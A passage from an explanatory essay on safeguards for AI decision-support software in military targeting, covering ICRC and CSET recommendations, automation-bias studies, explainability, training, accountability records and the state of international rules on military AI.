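The ICRC wants users to cross-check a system's output against all other intelligence that is reasonably available, and never to rely on the output alone for a legal assessment. When another source exists, cross-checking gives the officer knowledge she lacked, as the scout with binoculars did for the major. When none exists, as may be true of the man with the suspicious phone records, the rule forbids the attack. An army that followed the rule could answer for a larger share of its attacks, partly because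 it would not carry out those supported only by a system's output.

The second source also has to be independent, or two reports about the same phone would satisfy the rule.

It helps if the officer looks at the evidence before she sees the software's label. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so an army that chooses a screen by asking its officers which they prefer may choose a less effective one.

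Having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice is not enough if they have no evidence to look at afterwards. Holbrook's participants also gave their own answer first, and in most cases they still deferred to the robot.

### Showing how old and how uncertain the evidence is

The ICRC recommends that screens let users see how current a system's data are. Suppose a target list contains 1,000 buildings, and 1% of buildings change their use each year. The newest photographs are a year old for 900 of the buildings and ten years old for the other 100. About nine of the 900 and ten of the 100 will have changed use since they were photographed. If the screen shows the dates, staff can find about half of the outdated entries by checking the 100 buildings with the oldest photographs.

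The date shown has to be the date the photograph was taken. Staff had reportedly kept revalidating the school in Minab as a target, so a field marked "last reviewed" would have made a very old entry look recent.

Commanders at Minab reportedly had warnings about old intelligence and bypassed them. Warnings give people more knowledge, but they save lives only if someone acts on them. The software could instead block approval until somebody attaches a recent photograph, and allow only a senior officer to lift the block, in writing and under their own name. When the target is a fixed building, the delay would do the army very little harm because the building can't move.

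Uncertainty is harder to display because the figure on the screen may itself be wrong. The major's 85% expressed uncertainty, but it misled her because she didn't know it came from a test in which half the vehicles were tanks.

### Time to think

The ICRC suggests deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought, though the experiments on time pressure gave mixed results.

Extra time gives an officer more control only if she can use it to learn more, such as by calling a scout or opening a register. If she has only a score of 0.87 to look at, she will learn no more in ten minutes than in one. A minimum time is also easy to evade. An officer who must approve 40 targets in a shift could open ten recommendations at once and wait out the minimum time for all of them together. A cap on the number of targets each officer may approve would be harder to evade.

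### Limits on tasks and places

The ICRC says armed forces should ask whether to use a system at all before deciding how to use it. They should then restrict it to tasks and settings for which it has been rigorously tested. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use it. Such a limit would have protected the major better than a longer review, because her software's test results did not apply in a town full of excavators.

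She could have discovered this with ten inspections. Suppose a scout checks the first ten vehicles that the software labels as tanks, before anyone attacks them, and finds that only three are tanks. If 85% of the labels in the town were right, a result this poor would occur about once in 7,400 trials, so she could conclude that the figure did not hold there. CSET recommends certifying units regularly and sharing performance figures with data scientists, and a trial like this could be part of that.

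The ICRC wants much tighter limits on autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, where no civilians are present and for a limited time. These limits come close to describing a simple, unambiguous engagement. The ICRC sets no such general limits on decision support, which it expects people to use with judgement. But an officer who has 20 seconds for each name exercises very little judgement, and it is hard to see why her army should use the software on targets that the ICRC would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking.

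### Do explanations help soldiers or engineers?

The ICRC also wants systems to show users how inputs led to an output, without overwhelming them. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations can help people much in combat. He thinks they mainly help engineers, who can spend a week finding out why a system made one strange mistake. A soldier in a fight won't have time to read a complete explanation, and a shorter one may omit the factor that caused the error.

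A worthless explanation can also look convincing. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software highlights the parts of a photograph that support the label "Siberian husky", and highlights almost the same parts as evidence for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the highlights for "Siberian husky" would probably think that the label was well supported. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality, and assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system.

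Wood would rather have people who know their particular system well. He compares opaque software to a combat dog, whose handler cannot read its mind but has learned when it will and won't behave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, including sniffing for food and for something to roll in, but he doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much. He also thinks it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for a dog's mistakes.

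Experiments support part of his argument. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school entrance exam questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong.

Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue instead, in *Context is Everything*, that the right kind of transparency depends on the operation. The operator of an underwater vehicle that may have found a mine needs an indication of confidence immediately. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can study a detailed audit. This suggests a reply to Wood, because targeting varies just as much, and the objection about time is weak when the target is a building that has been in a database for ten years.

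The comparison with dogs is also weaker for decision support than for the weapons that Wood mostly discusses. A handler has to judge whether it is safe to release the dog. An officer who approves a strike must also be able to say why this man is a target, and it is not enough to say that the software is usually right. Handlers see their dogs misbehave, but the officer may never learn whether the men she approved as targets were fighters. An update can also change the software overnight, so her experience with the old version may no longer be a reliable guide.

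Wood is right that an explanation is a poor substitute for experience with a system. But an explanation can still help when it points to something the officer can check, as it did when the display highlighted the fishing boat's harpoon for the submarine crew.

### Training

General lessons about AI may not help much, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggested. The ICRC asks for training on the particular system, including how it fails and how an enemy could deceive it. CSET wants operators in lethal operations to pass an exam.

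Letting people experience automation failures in training seems more promising than warning them about failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the automation fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though not as thoroughly as they should have. The evidence from soldiers is weaker, because nobody could show that the West Point cadets' better results were due to training.

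Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. An army could do the same by adding known civilian buildings to the targets its software recommends to officers, as long as the software blocked any attack on them. The army would then know how often each officer catches these mistakes, which is better evidence of the officer's ability to check recommendations than a certificate from a training course.

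Training teaches an officer more about the software and makes her more likely to use the control she has, but it can't give her information that nobody has collected, such as a missing photograph.

### Records and named officers

A record of what the officer saw can help the next officer, though it comes too late to help her with that decision. The ICRC wants reviews after attacks to examine how reliable the system was and how people responded to it, and wants armies to be able to suspend a system until it is fixed. CSET suggests that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" who documents mistakes, much as safety officers document accidents.

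Punishing people for mistakes can make it harder to learn from them, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what went wrong. The American armed forces keep safety investigations of aircraft accidents separate from legal and disciplinary ones so that crews can speak openly. If they did the same for targeting software, engineers might learn of errors sooner, but prosecutors and families would not see some of the frankest testimony.

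Putting one officer's name on each decision assigns blame, but it may also change how people decide. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those people had other information to check, however. If an officer has no second source and only two minutes per target, being accountable can only make her worry more. An officer named on a decision should therefore have the power to hold the strike, and the record should also name whoever set the pace.

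### Does checking help the enemy?

Suppose an army's software labels 100 vehicles as rocket launchers, but 20 of them are delivery vans. The army fires at all 100 immediately and destroys 80 launchers and 20 vans. Its opponent has the same software and the same 100 labels, but spends ten minutes checking each vehicle. Meanwhile, three in ten drive away, leaving 56 launchers and 14 vans. The check identifies all but one of the remaining vans, so the opponent destroys 56 launchers and one van.

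The first army destroyed 24 more launchers than the second, but also 19 more vans and whoever was inside them. It used 100 missiles, while the second used 57. With only 57 missiles, the first army would have destroyed about 46 launchers and 11 vans, ten fewer launchers than the second. Skipping the check therefore helps an army mainly when targets can escape and missiles are plentiful. Against a depot or a headquarters building, which cannot move, skipping the check saves a little time at most.

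Speed can be a real advantage, and it matters morally too, because a launcher that escapes may fire at a town. But speed is often most needed where mistakes about civilians are least likely. Wood mentions AI pilots trained for dogfights between fighter jets, where there are few bystanders to confuse with the enemy. Defence against incoming missiles is similar.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, concedes that Western armies cannot choose targets at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight, but wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it. Summers also wants allies to agree now on which judgements should remain human. In Britain, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the military should carry it out. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support a peace settlement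 needs, or lose the cooperation of local people who provide intelligence.

This gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to check. That reason is weaker for a government with few allies to lose and no free press to embarrass it, so we can't assume that the more careful side will always come out ahead. The legal duty to take precautions applies either way, even if the enemy takes none, although the "feasible" check may be shorter for a moving launcher than for a depot.

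### Which rules are binding?

States have written few binding rules specifically for military AI, and diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the members of the UN's convention on conventional weapons gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered Minab if, as American officials maintain, people made the final decision.

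The UN General Assembly has taken up decision support separately. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises the replies. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 provided for three days of informal talks. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the five. Neither resolution requires any state to change how it chooses targets.

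UN talks on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed measures from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the talks could grow into a single permanent forum, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

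In September 2025, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched, published *Responsible by Design*. The report calls for national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and rigorous testing. Only one of its five core recommendations, on nuclear weapons, calls for a legally binding commitment. The report also says engineers should build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Engineers can give an operator the evidence and time she needs to be responsible. If they don't, declaring her responsible makes her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

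The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Among other things, they promise to train users, define each system's uses clearly, test systems and be able to switch them off. The Declaration covers decision support but is not legally binding.

American officers must follow Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It therefore covers a gun that points out possible targets to its crew, but generally not separate planning software such as Maven.

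| Rule or proposal | Who must follow it | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take precautions (Article 57) | All states, by treaty or custom | Yes |
| Legal review of new weapons and methods (Article 36) | States that have joined Additional Protocol I | Yes, as the ICRC reads it |
| Directive 3000.09 | The American military | Mainly when it is part of a weapon |
| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Nobody | Yes |
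| 2023 Political Declaration | Nobody | Yes |
| ICRC recommendations | Nobody, except where they restate existing law | Yes |
| GC REAIM recommendations | Nobody | Yes |
| Possible accord on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |

Article 57 is therefore the most important rule for decision support, although it was not written with such systems in mind. It requires an officer to make whatever checks are feasible, but it sets no minimum time for them or maximum age for a photograph, and it does not say what counts as a second source. Armies could set these standards in their own orders without waiting for a new treaty.

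American policy has moved towards speed instead. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI faster, and told officials to write contracts that let the military use suppliers' models for any lawful purpose. Under such a contract, a supplier that wanted to keep its model out of targeting would have to rely on the military's own limits.

The department has also lost many of the people who could carry out checks. Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022, but the center has since lost most of its staff. Centcom's own team for preventing civilian deaths has reportedly lost most of its staff too.
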